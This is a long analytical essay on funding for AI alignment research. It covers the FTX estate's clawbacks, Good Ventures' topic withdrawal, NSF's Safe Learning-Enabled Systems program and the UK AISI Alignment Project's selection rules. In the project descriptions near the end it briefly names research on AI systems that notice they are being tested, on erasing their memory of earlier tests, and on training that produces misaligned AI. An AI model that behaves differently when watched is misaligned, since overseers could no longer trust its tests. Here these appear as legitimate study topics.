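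The best-documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects. Its *EV updates* reports that it paid the estate $26,786,503, everything its British and American arms had received from FTX in 2022. Some of the money came from other donors, who knew about the settlement and supported it. The British arm's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024), published while the charity was under investigation.

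In October 2023 the estate also asked the court for a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

According to Molly's later post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate's deadline for suing American grantees passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension. Grantees who had already been sued or had agreed to extend the deadline were still at legal risk. One recipient in New Zealand, where the limit is six years, was not completely sure of being safe. Another recipient, whose grant was probably too small to pursue, gave the whole amount to charities after the deadline passed.

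A federal grantee whose award is cancelled can normally keep what it has properly spent. A Future Fund grantee could do everything it had promised, keep perfect records, and still owe the money back. Donors rarely go bankrupt like this, so the comparison has little bearing on the typical foundation, but it does show that the light paperwork of private grants doesn't protect grantees from problems on the donor's side.

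Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment researchers lost their income or left the field. The fund's end also removed the only donor comparable in size to Good Ventures. Moskovitz wrote, in the forum discussion of his own later withdrawal, that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening". FTX also damaged his reputation, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

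### Good Ventures withdraws from some topics

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of topics and, by default, enter no new ones in the near term. Those topics made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of its giving in any one area. It said that working on so many topics had "stretched us too thin", since its leaders needed time and energy to engage with each one. Good Ventures made this decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

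Good Ventures published no list of the topics it would not fund. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He named only one area that his staff had hoped to explore and Good Ventures would not fund, which was research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally ("digital minds"). A commenter listed wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and, less certainly, gene editing. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, where much alignment theory first appears. He wrote that Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund Lightcone either, although Lightcone works on AI safety.

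Moskovitz joined the discussion and gave several reasons. He lacked conviction about some of the work, such as insect welfare, and thought the money would do more for chickens, cows or pigs. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He also felt responsible for what his money supported, including speakers he loathed at events he later discovered he had paid for.

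Reputation was one of these reasons, though he objected when readers reduced them all to "PR risk". As an example of how a donor can be blamed for a grantee's other activities, he described a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, then San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant had nothing to do with Boudin, and Moskovitz had not voted for him, but people in the city still held it against Moskovitz, and a public statement helped only a little.

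Habryka thought the new policy worked more like a blacklist of methods and associations than a narrower set of priorities. He feared that researchers would avoid any conclusion that might embarrass a donor. Moskovitz accepted that, going by Habryka's account of how people felt, his decisions were having a chilling effect, and said he would try to limit it. He said he had first tried to cut individual grants but could not predict which ones would cause trouble, so he had needed to make broader cuts. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. In 2017, Karnofsky had described a much more relaxed relationship, in which he and Tuna would defer completely to an officer on a tenth of grants.

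His argument partly resembles the case of the official in the earlier table, who loses *k* units for every failure. Here the penalty applies to a grant that embarrasses the donor, whether or not the research succeeds, and it hardly depends on the size of the grant. If a $100,000 grant can worry a donor as much as a $10 million one, small grants on strange topics are the obvious ones to drop, however good they are per dollar.

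A cut that is small for the donor can be large for a field. If Good Ventures was giving $600 million a year, 5 percent would be $30 million, almost as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. A few months after the announcement, Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other invertebrate and wild animal projects. It had raised some money for its work on digital minds but had found no long-term commitment.

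In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. It was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-center AI policy and futurism. The reversal came about 16 months after the original decision, which is longer than most small organisations can go without a main funder.

The withdrawal mostly affected funding for neighbouring questions and for some of the places where theorists meet and publish. Technical alignment funding as a whole did not shrink, since Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety, security and field-building roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Moskovitz also said AI safety deserved more of his attention.

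### What donors have tried

Years before any of this, Karnofsky proposed one remedy, which was for funders to publish their reasoning. In 2012 he was running GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. He wrote in *Accountability in Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2012) that it was fine to fund a project that might fail, as long as the funder could recognise, document and publicly discuss the failure and learn from it. He wanted funders to set a plan in advance for deciding whether a project had worked. He said most funders he had talked to did not know their own track records well. His example was VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell had recommended. The charity had hoped the government would take over a project it had started, and GiveWell reported that this had not happened.

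By 2016 Karnofsky had come to worry that writing for the public made staff avoid grants that were hard to justify. In 2024 Moskovitz said that critics used any extra information against him, so he would choose "to be less legible". One otherwise sympathetic commenter felt that Open Philanthropy's public statements had become more carefully crafted and less frank. Published reasoning has helped outsiders, who could not have criticised the MIRI review if Open Philanthropy had kept it private. But a donor can stop publishing at any time, and has most reason to do so when a decision is controversial.

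Outside review is another remedy. Reich later proposed subjecting foundations to peer review and limiting how long they can exist, according to Giving Compass, a website for donors. Time limits would do little here, because Good Ventures already plans to spend its money within its founders' lifetimes and the Future Fund lasted less than a year. Review can improve the choice of projects, as it probably did for MIRI in 2016, but reviewers who read proposals learn nothing about the donor's finances or what will embarrass the donor next year. Reviewing the foundation itself, as Reich proposed, comes closer to addressing those risks, but neither donor is known to have tried it.

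Regranting lets more people choose grants, but the money still comes from the same donors. The Future Fund planned to review its results systematically from October 2022, a month before it collapsed, so people probably learned little from its partly randomised comparison. Moskovitz once suggested giving a lump sum to an independent regrantor so that critics could not blame him for its decisions. His staff told him this was naive, because critics would still trace the money back to him. His experience with the Boudin grant suggests they were right. Habryka agreed that an endowment might still expose Moskovitz to blame, but favoured one because it would make the field's funders more diverse.

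The remaining remedy is to find more donors. Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures "a structural risk", particularly for work on global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that it had begun to advise other funders at scale, with "a surprising degree of early success". Habryka doubted that this would make those donors independent, because he expected staff to keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation when advising someone else. He thought a new large donor should set up a separate organisation. Another commenter noted that many think tanks began with a single funder and later served several. Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that helped.

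Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from building programs through which other donors could give. Moskovitz said he regretted this if it was true. In 2025 Coefficient Giving was still far larger than the smaller funders, though by then some of its money came from donors other than Good Ventures.

### Political pressure and new money

Congress cannot cut a foundation's budget, but politicians can tax or investigate it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on the investment income of the largest foundations from 1.39 percent to 10 percent, but the Senate dropped the increase. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum directing investigators to look into organisations that fund political violence, and the Justice Department pressed prosecutors to investigate the Open Society Foundations of George Soros, a major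 donor to liberal causes. The foundations denied supporting violence. None of these measures was about AI research, and a tax on investment income would not single out particular grants. But a donor who fears an investigation, like an NSF official, has reason to think about how a grant will look.

In the 2024 discussion, a year before these attacks, Moskovitz, who has given heavily to Democrats, mentioned anxiety about "potential retribution" for his political work. He did not say that this anxiety had led him to drop any research topic. Good Ventures' later interest in right-of-center AI policy might be protection or a response to which party held power, and Good Ventures has not explained which.

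Companies have applied pressure too. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plan and asked about their funding. A small group has to pay a lawyer to respond, and some donors may not want to be named in the response.

The largest new fortunes that could reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures come from AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion and committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Even a small part of this money, if it went to alignment, could exceed everything Coefficient Giving spends on it.

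Both fortunes consist largely of shares in companies that build advanced AI with deep learning. A theorist who thinks deep learning cannot produce a safe superhuman system would be asking these donors to fund an argument against their own products. Some might do so, since several have publicly worried about the same danger. But a fall in the companies' value would shrink both fortunes at once, much as FTX's collapse ended every grant that depended on it.

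## The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

Donors can also give money to a public agency and let it choose the projects. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did this in 2023, when they joined NSF in funding a call for proposals, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning parts, such as a self-driving car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The three funders planned to spend $20 million over two years on research into designing such systems so that people could be highly confident of their safety (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023).

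Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF for the program among its grants on risks from advanced AI. If the partners gave nothing else, NSF's budget covered the remaining three-quarters of the planned funding.

### Who held which power

NSF chose the reviewers, ran the review and decided on the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read the proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. NSF also shares the grantees' annual and final reports with them. Employees of the two organizations could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support, which kept them from helping friends in the field win awards.

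The partners had more say over the program's aims. NSF described the program as building on the three organisations' joint goals, and the partners' logos appeared below its own at the top of the call. Neither NSF nor the partners seem to have published who drafted which parts of the call. The partners could also decline to fund another round, as any donor can.

The partners may have gained more from seeing the proposals than from watching the panels. If reviewers had scored an unusual but promising idea poorly, Open Philanthropy could have contacted the researcher and funded it directly. The call had no rule about this, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have done it.

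### What applicants had to write

Researchers could apply for a Foundation project, worth up to $800,000 over at most three years, or a Synergy project, worth up to $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards a year. All nine awards at their maximum sizes would have used the full $10 million planned for the year.

Each proposal had 15 pages for the project description, which had to include four sections with set headings.

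| Section | What the applicant had to explain |
|---|---|
| Components | Which parts of the system learn, and why they suit it |
| Rationale | In plain language, what it means for the whole system to be safe, in mathematical terms or in terms of tests, and why this is critical |
| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it is |
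| Validation | How the team will check that technique through simulation, prototypes and use in an actual system, which could be a small-scale one |

NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of these sections, or if it was a Synergy proposal with no experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. Reviewers then judged all four sections alongside NSF's two usual criteria, so a token paragraph under "Validation" could pass the staff check but still lower the proposal's rating.

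NSF also excluded projects that improved safety mainly by making systems more accurate on standard tasks, and research on securing systems against adversaries. A team could study a car that misreads a stop sign covered in snow, but probably not one that misreads a sign someone has put stickers on to fool it. NSF may have excluded security research because it has a separate cybersecurity program.

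Other passages left room for alignment. NSF invited proposals for new ways to inspect the internal logic of trained models, and it accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible. Its list of dangerous behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a phrase that NSF (2023) repeated in its notice of a webinar for applicants. For example, a delivery robot trained in buildings where the reception desk is always beside the lift might learn to find lifts instead of desks. In a building where the desk is elsewhere, it might steer skilfully around every obstacle and then leave the parcel at the lift. Alignment researchers worry about the same kind of failure in far more capable systems.

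The required sections suit this problem less well than the list does. NSF said the program would succeed if developers could give rigorous evidence that a system meets precise safety specifications. The delivery robot could meet a specification that it never hits anyone and never exceeds walking speed, and still go to the wrong place. Its engineers can fix this by adding the desk's location, but nobody knows how to specify "do what the user really wants" as precisely for a general-purpose assistant. Much alignment research is about how to do that. An applicant could propose to work on it, but would also have to propose a specification.

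### A paper on logical uncertainty under these rules

Suppose MIRI had applied for $800,000 to extend logical induction, its method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims as if they were market prices. It would probably have been eligible, since the call was open to independent nonprofit research laboratories in the United States. It would have had to apply for a Foundation-size grant, because it had no actual system to experiment on.

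Under "Components", MIRI would have to name the learning parts of a system. Logical induction learns from patterns, but nobody has built a system around it. MIRI could fill this section by describing a future AI agent that uses logical induction to predict how its successor will behave, though reviewers might fairly object that the agent does not exist.

The "Rationale" section is easier to write than one might expect, because NSF's list of dangerous behaviour also included reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations, and logical uncertainty is about how confident a reasoner should be in claims it cannot check. MIRI would still have to explain how better probabilities make the whole system safe. They are at most one part of that, since a system with perfectly sensible probabilities could still do harm if it pursued the wrong goal.

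Under "Safety Plan", NSF wanted mathematical claims about safety to account for error bounds, which is a problem for logical induction. It guarantees that prices settle near sensible values in the long run, but gives no useful limit on how long that takes. The price of a ticket on the digit 7 could still be 30 cents after a million digits without contradicting the theorem. An engineer therefore cannot use the theorem to work out how far off the system's confidence might be on a given day.

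A candid proposal from MIRI would fail at the "Validation" section. At a billion steps a second, MIRI's earlier method for one half of the problem might take about four seconds at one setting and nearly 600 years at the next. MIRI could run a toy version, but reviewers would learn little from it about any actual learning system. Staff would return the proposal unreviewed if MIRI left the section out. If MIRI wrote that it would check its work by proving theorems, reviewers would see that it had no plan for tests.

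MIRI might have had a better chance with a different project. It could train a neural network to forecast the output of slow computer programs, then check the forecasts once the programs finished. If the network claimed 90 percent confidence in 1,000 forecasts and got 897 right, its confidence would be justified. If it got only 700 right, it would be showing the unjustified confidence on NSF's list. This project would have a learning component, a measurable notion of safety and a test, and reviewers outside alignment could judge it. But it would no longer address how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, because nobody can run that successor to check the agent's forecasts.

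A theorist who read the call would probably see all this before writing a proposal. NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether any theorists applied.

### What the money paid for

On October 31, 2023, NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in all, or about $1 million each. At least two more awards followed in 2024. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported $800,000 for two computer scientists at the University of Illinois, and Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reported $400,000 for the engineer Kyriakos Vamvoudakis. The dates suggest both awards came from the January 2024 deadline. The table sorts the 13 projects by main subject.

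| Subject | What the project studies | Institutions | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | A monitor that watches robots and self-driving cars and steps in when needed | Princeton | 2023 |
| Physical systems | Power grids during rare events | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | 2023 |
| Physical systems | Autonomous machines that adapt to unknown obstacles | Illinois, South Carolina | 2023 |
| Physical systems | Stress tests for self-driving software | Virginia | 2023 |
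| Physical systems | Safety checks for autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | 2023 |
| General methods | Detecting data unlike the training data | Wisconsin–Madison | 2023 |
| General methods | Reinforcement learning that considers the whole range of outcomes | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | 2023 |
| General methods | Reinforcement learning from precise specifications | Pennsylvania | 2023 |
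| General methods | Linking a system's design to monitoring during use | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | 2023 |
| General methods | Reinforcement learning that predicts whether its actions will be safe | Georgia Tech | 2024 |
| Generative AI | Theory for keeping generative AI to its intended behaviour | Harvard | 2023 |
| Generative AI | Limits on what AI systems generate | UCLA, Illinois | 2023 |
| Generative AI | Automatic safety measures for language models | Illinois | 2024 |

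Some projects could be grouped differently. For example, the Pennsylvania team that works from specifications includes robotics researchers, and *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) places the team's award in the Synergy class, which required an experiment on an actual system. Two awards are also too few to show how NSF divided the second year's money.

The Nebraska–Augusta project shows what safety evidence means in much of this work. According to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the project aims to give both yes-or-no answers and numerical measures of safety. For example, a single artificial neuron might decide whether a car brakes. It receives two sensor readings, *x* and *y*, computes 2*x* − *y*, and brakes if the result is above 1. If *x* is always between 0.9 and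 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. This proves, without testing, that the car brakes for every reading in those ranges.

If the neuron brakes only above 1.3, the answer to "does it always brake?" is no. But if all readings in those ranges are equally likely, it still brakes about 94 percent of the time, and an engineer can decide whether that is enough.

A real network has thousands or billions of such steps, and small overestimates of the range can build up until the proof is useless. Xiang (2025), who leads Augusta's part of the project, reported work on compressing networks and on replacing large ones with small ones that are easier to verify. A self-driving car may be able to use a smaller network, but it is hard to shrink a large language model without losing the abilities people want.

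The Harvard project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, is the closest to speculative alignment work. It aims for mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. So NSF's rules did not exclude theory, even about the long term, when the researchers tied it to an existing kind of system.

One part of the 2024 Illinois project, "Alignment Safety", is meant to bring a language model's answers into line with what users want, especially by avoiding false or misleading ones. The team also wants to measure how consistent a model's answers are without relying on human labels, which vary from person to person and take time to collect. This is alignment research in a broad sense, and other computer scientists can check it. None of the published summaries mentions AI systems that deceive their developers or become more capable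 than people.

### After the second deadline

NSF planned awards under the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program only for 2023 and 2024, and its web page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now lists the program as archived. The grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025, for a workshop that also invited researchers from outside the program. The host, the ASSET Center, gave the workshop's purpose in its notice, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, as "to broaden the scope of SLES".

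According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware) or the study of computer-controlled machines. The workshop's organisers therefore invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems and defences against them, a topic the program's 2023 call for proposals had excluded. Its members found it difficult in practice to prove strong limits on a language model's behaviour.

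Participants agreed that safety depends on context but did not share a definition of it. Some meant that a car never exceeds the speed limit, some that a system resists attack, and others that people can understand what a system is doing. NSF had avoided this problem by making each applicant define safety for one system. That approach works well for a car but gives the field little help in deciding what safety should mean for a general-purpose AI.

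The report called for a new research program on AI safety and argued that the government should pay for it because companies find it hard to make money from safety. NSF did not reopen the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program and has since dissolved the computer science divisions that ran it.

The existing grants had longer to run, since a three-year award from 2023 would normally end in late 2026 and a four-year one in 2027. In 2025, NSF cancelled nearly all its grants to Harvard and suspended about 300 at UCLA, so the projects it had funded at those two universities under the program may have been interrupted before courts reversed those actions. GrantEngine, a website that copies NSF's records, lists the Nebraska–Augusta project under a newer award number that appears to date from 2026. A researcher may have moved to another university and taken the grant along.

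### Whether the partners wanted something else

NSF's norms governed the awards. Its staff picked the reviewers, its rules required a testable notion of safety, and the winners mostly came from fields used to defining safety that way. Michael Littman, who then led one of the divisions in charge, described the challenge in terms more familiar to engineers than to theorists of future AI agents. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research*, he described it as developing completely safe software.

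It is much less clear that the partners would have chosen differently. In its record of the grant, Open Philanthropy describes the program as research into ways to "guarantee" the safety of machine learning systems, which is close to NSF's language. Open Philanthropy's open calls in 2021 and 2025 also left little or no room for research on logical uncertainty, and it funded MIRI through direct grants instead. A researcher with MIRI's ideas whom Open Philanthropy's staff did not know would probably have failed in both funders' competitions.

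The evidence that the two funders differed is stronger on adversaries. Four of the eight topics Open Philanthropy starred in its 2025 call were in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can make AI systems misbehave and how to prevent it. NSF's call two years earlier had excluded security against adversaries. But by 2025 far more people were trying to trick language models into harmful answers. Participants in the NSF workshop discussed such attacks the month Open Philanthropy published its call, so the workshop and the call may both have been responses to the same change in AI.

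Open Philanthropy also gave language models more weight than NSF did. In 2023 it invited tests of language-model agents in its own call for proposals, while only two of NSF's 11 projects that year concerned generative AI. Open Philanthropy may have disliked NSF's choices, or it may have been dividing the work with NSF. It could already fund language-model experiments on its own, but it would have had more trouble reaching control engineers in Nebraska or power-grid specialists in Virginia, who know how to apply to NSF and may never have heard of Open Philanthropy.

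For unusual bets, Karnofsky preferred to trust people rather than scoring procedures. The $5 million grant to NSF fits that view if Open Philanthropy saw verification as solid engineering research that a panel could judge well. Open Philanthropy has not published an assessment of the results.

NSF took about five months from its first deadline to its announcement, while Open Philanthropy allowed itself two months for full proposals in its 2025 call.

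## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund gives its partners more of a say than Open Philanthropy had in the call it co-funded with NSF, where NSF made all the award decisions and Open Philanthropy could only observe. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from governments, foundations and AI companies, and the institute had chosen the first 60 projects. Several of them are theoretical, although the written rules seem to favour proposals with predictable results.

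### Who paid

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project's founding partners included British and Canadian public bodies such as ARIA, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic. Six more partners joined in February 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Few partners have said how much they gave. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with government and private funding, committed C$1 million. AWS gave free cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), promised up to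 £5 million of computing, but it is unclear whether the total includes this.

Coefficient Giving is not among the Alignment Project's named partners. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million. Transformer defined these projects narrowly, and Coefficient Giving's own figure, which covers more kinds of work, is far higher. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving.

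### From 800 applications to 60 awards

Applicants first submitted a short form with a strict word limit and a rough budget. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A theorist without an employer, or a typical PhD student, could only join someone else's project.

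The institute first checked each applicant's eligibility and finances. Its own researchers, called research sponsors, then judged the ideas against five criteria. The table shortens the criteria, and UK AISI's *How to apply* gives their full wording.

| Criterion | What the proposal had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, realistic for the time and money |
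| Innovation | Originality, beyond "incremental improvements to existing work" |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to their use by developers, policymakers or others |
| Capacity | A team with the skills and track record to deliver, and a justified budget |

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so strength on one could not make up for weakness on another. Suppose a proposal normally has a 95 percent chance of passing each criterion, and the judgements are independent. A sound, fairly original experiment passes all five 77 percent of the time. A bold theory with only a 50 percent chance on feasibility and on actionability passes 21 percent of the time. A routine extension of a well-known experiment, with a 25 percent chance on innovation, passes 20 percent of the time. The rule works against unoriginal proposals as well as impractical ones, and how much it affects each depends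 on how strictly reviewers apply each criterion.

Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to develop a full application with a research sponsor, who helped them plan the work, settle the budget and explain how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers assessed the applications, and a board made the final decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the assessment panel because the institute worried that they would argue for projects they had helped to shape.

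| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | More than 800 | | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | At most 7.5% |

About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful proposals were rejected at the first stage, before any outside reviewer had scored them. Some may have failed the eligibility checks, but the institute's own researchers probably made most of the selections. The fund was less of a panel competition than its formal rules suggest. The original timetable also allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist, which meant assessing more than 100 applications a day. A specialist can spot a promising idea that quickly in a familiar area, but needs longer in an unfamiliar one.

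### What each funder could decide

Under the published rules, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders could also attach their own terms to a grant. In principle, one partner could therefore have funded a project that another considered too strange, as with the separate tracks of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

CIFAR is the clearest case of a partner acting separately. It paid for four projects, all in Canada, through its own research program. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each project receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, as well as computing. That is roughly £90,000, a fifth of the £450,000 average implied by the fund's total. CIFAR evidently chose by country, but nobody seems to have published its scores or shown that it used different criteria. Its projects draw on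 game theory, statistics and physics, much like the rest of the fund.

The arrangement also mattered for companies, because British subsidy rules may bar a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years. This limit generally does not apply to universities and charities. The institute told applicants that some funders in the group would accept companies, subject to extra checks.

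OpenAI was in a more delicate position because it would be paying outsiders to study the dangers of products like its own. It said its money would not influence which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing supports this, at least for the first round, because OpenAI's contribution became public on the day of the awards. Nobody has reported that any company vetoed or promoted a project.

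Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, sits on the fund's expert advisory board and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account, and under its rules the advisers have a role in the fund's direction but no vote on awards. The institute has not explained how it handled LawZero's application.

### Ten of the projects

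The institute and the winners' employers have described at least ten of the 60 projects. The table sorts the described projects by main method. "Mixed" means that a team develops mathematical or statistical methods and tests them on models or data, or seems likely to.

| Project | Led from | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How training could produce a misaligned AI that poses catastrophic risk | Stanford | Theory |
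| Economic theory of rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | Yale, MIT | Theory |
| Game theory for safety guarantees when several AI agents interact | Toronto | Theory |
| What data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Stanford | Mixed |
| Whether corrective training after release can be trusted | Alberta | Mixed |
| Estimating the chance of very rare failures in language models | Alberta | Mixed |
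| Simulated physics data for testing theories of how AI learns | Toronto | Mixed |
| A training method with more predictable results | Stanford | Mixed |
| "Scientist AI", in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | LawZero | Building and testing |
| Models that notice when someone is testing them | ELLIS Institute, Tübingen | Building and testing |

Three of the ten projects are mainly theory, and five more have a substantial theoretical or statistical part. The institute picked three of the ten to show the fund's range, and employers announced the other seven, so they are not a random sample. They are enough to show that theory received some of the £27 million, but not how much. The institute says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory (the mathematical study of how systems learn from data), economics and cognitive science, among other fields.

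The Stanford project on misalignment, led by Ben Van Roy, aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. This alignment work is speculative because no such system exists to compare the model with.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study problems that arise only with machines. For example, a developer can erase an AI system's memory of earlier tests, whereas an employer cannot make an accountant forget last week's audit. A system that cannot tell how often people have tested it may behave differently from one that can. The project aims to work out how developers could use such choices to control AI.

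None of the ten descriptions mentions logical uncertainty or the question of how an AI agent could trust its successor. The theorists start from training, incentives or statistics. These subjects have large academic communities, so outsiders can judge the quality of the mathematics even if they doubt its premise.

The mixture broadly follows the institute's published agenda, which consists of questions for particular disciplines. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* orders these questions roughly "from most theoretical to most empirical". *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short Effective Altruism Forum post, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", citing its sections on information theory, game theory and cognitive science. Open Philanthropy's call five months earlier had been mostly for experiments.

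But the two funders' interests overlap. Bei Jiang's project in Alberta studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal, the problem that Open Philanthropy had recommended to theorists. Both funders have supported the ELLIS Institute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on an additional stage of alignment training for language models, acknowledges grants from both.

### Rules that favour safe proposals

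The fund's stated terms were poorly suited to a project like Van Roy's. The feasibility criterion required expected outcomes and a realistic plan, and the actionability criterion required a path to practical use. The track record criterion favoured established researchers. The institute recommended projects of four to six months, which is very short for developing new theory.

The payment terms are stricter still, because the institute pays monthly in arrears, only after the grantee has spent the money and reported on agreed milestones. It pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A team with £450,000 for a year spends £37,500 a month. If the institute pays a month after each report, the team has to find about two months' spending, or £75,000, from elsewhere. With £1 million over six months, it would need about £333,000. A university can cover this from its own funds, but few small nonprofits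 can.

Milestones are also awkward for theorists because research can produce a useful result other than the one promised. A team might promise to prove by the sixth month that a training method is safe, and instead find a counterexample. Other researchers may learn more from this than from the proof, but the team has missed its milestone. If a project cannot be completed, the institute's rules allow a review that can end the funding or lead to a demand for part of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided". A counterexample ought to be a valid reason, but the team would depend on someone accepting it.

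Other terms are lighter than those of a US federal grant. The fund pays all eligible costs, including a reasonable share of rent and administration, instead of a flat rate for overhead. Grantees cannot spend the money on staff training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills. The fund can therefore draw economists into alignment research more easily than it can develop new alignment theorists.

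### Why theorists won money anyway

The institute applied at least one of its rules flexibly. The ELLIS Institute reports a two-year grant that fully supports five researchers, and CIFAR's grants last at least one year. The institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and that a research paper counted as a deliverable. A theorist could therefore meet the demand for "tangible outputs" by promising to write up the work, but that promise would not have satisfied NSF's validation requirement.

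The views of the institute's staff probably mattered more. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, they wrote that they had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". So besides being open to theory, they had looked at what other funders and researchers were doing and chosen to be different. They also conceded that some areas got more detail only because the institute or its collaborators had worked on them, and they invited proposals in areas they had not listed.

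Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, expects a phase shift beyond human-level AI, which gives him a reason to want arguments that do not depend on testing today's models. Two advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, made a related case on the UK AISI website. Lincoln argued for provable guarantees when a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". A capable system that searches hard for a loophole may find one that testers missed, whereas a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. The board also included a more experimental approach, since another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which does more experimental work.

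The institute's Challenge Fund used nearly the same procedure as the Alignment Project, with short applications followed by full ones, research sponsors and monthly payment in arrears, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. But the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on security problems such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse. The institute used similar procedures for quite different subjects within five months, which suggests that the wording of the call, and the views behind it, steered the topics more than the procedure did. The comparison is limited because the Alignment Project also had more partners and larger grants, and a full account of what each fund paid for would make it stronger.

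The research sponsors gave theorists a further advantage. An economist who has never worked on alignment may have a good model but not know how to explain its use to a safety panel. The Alignment Project gave such applicants several weeks with a sponsor who knew how to do this. Coaching could not help applicants rejected at the first stage, but the researchers who read those applications were the same ones who had decided that the field underrated theory.

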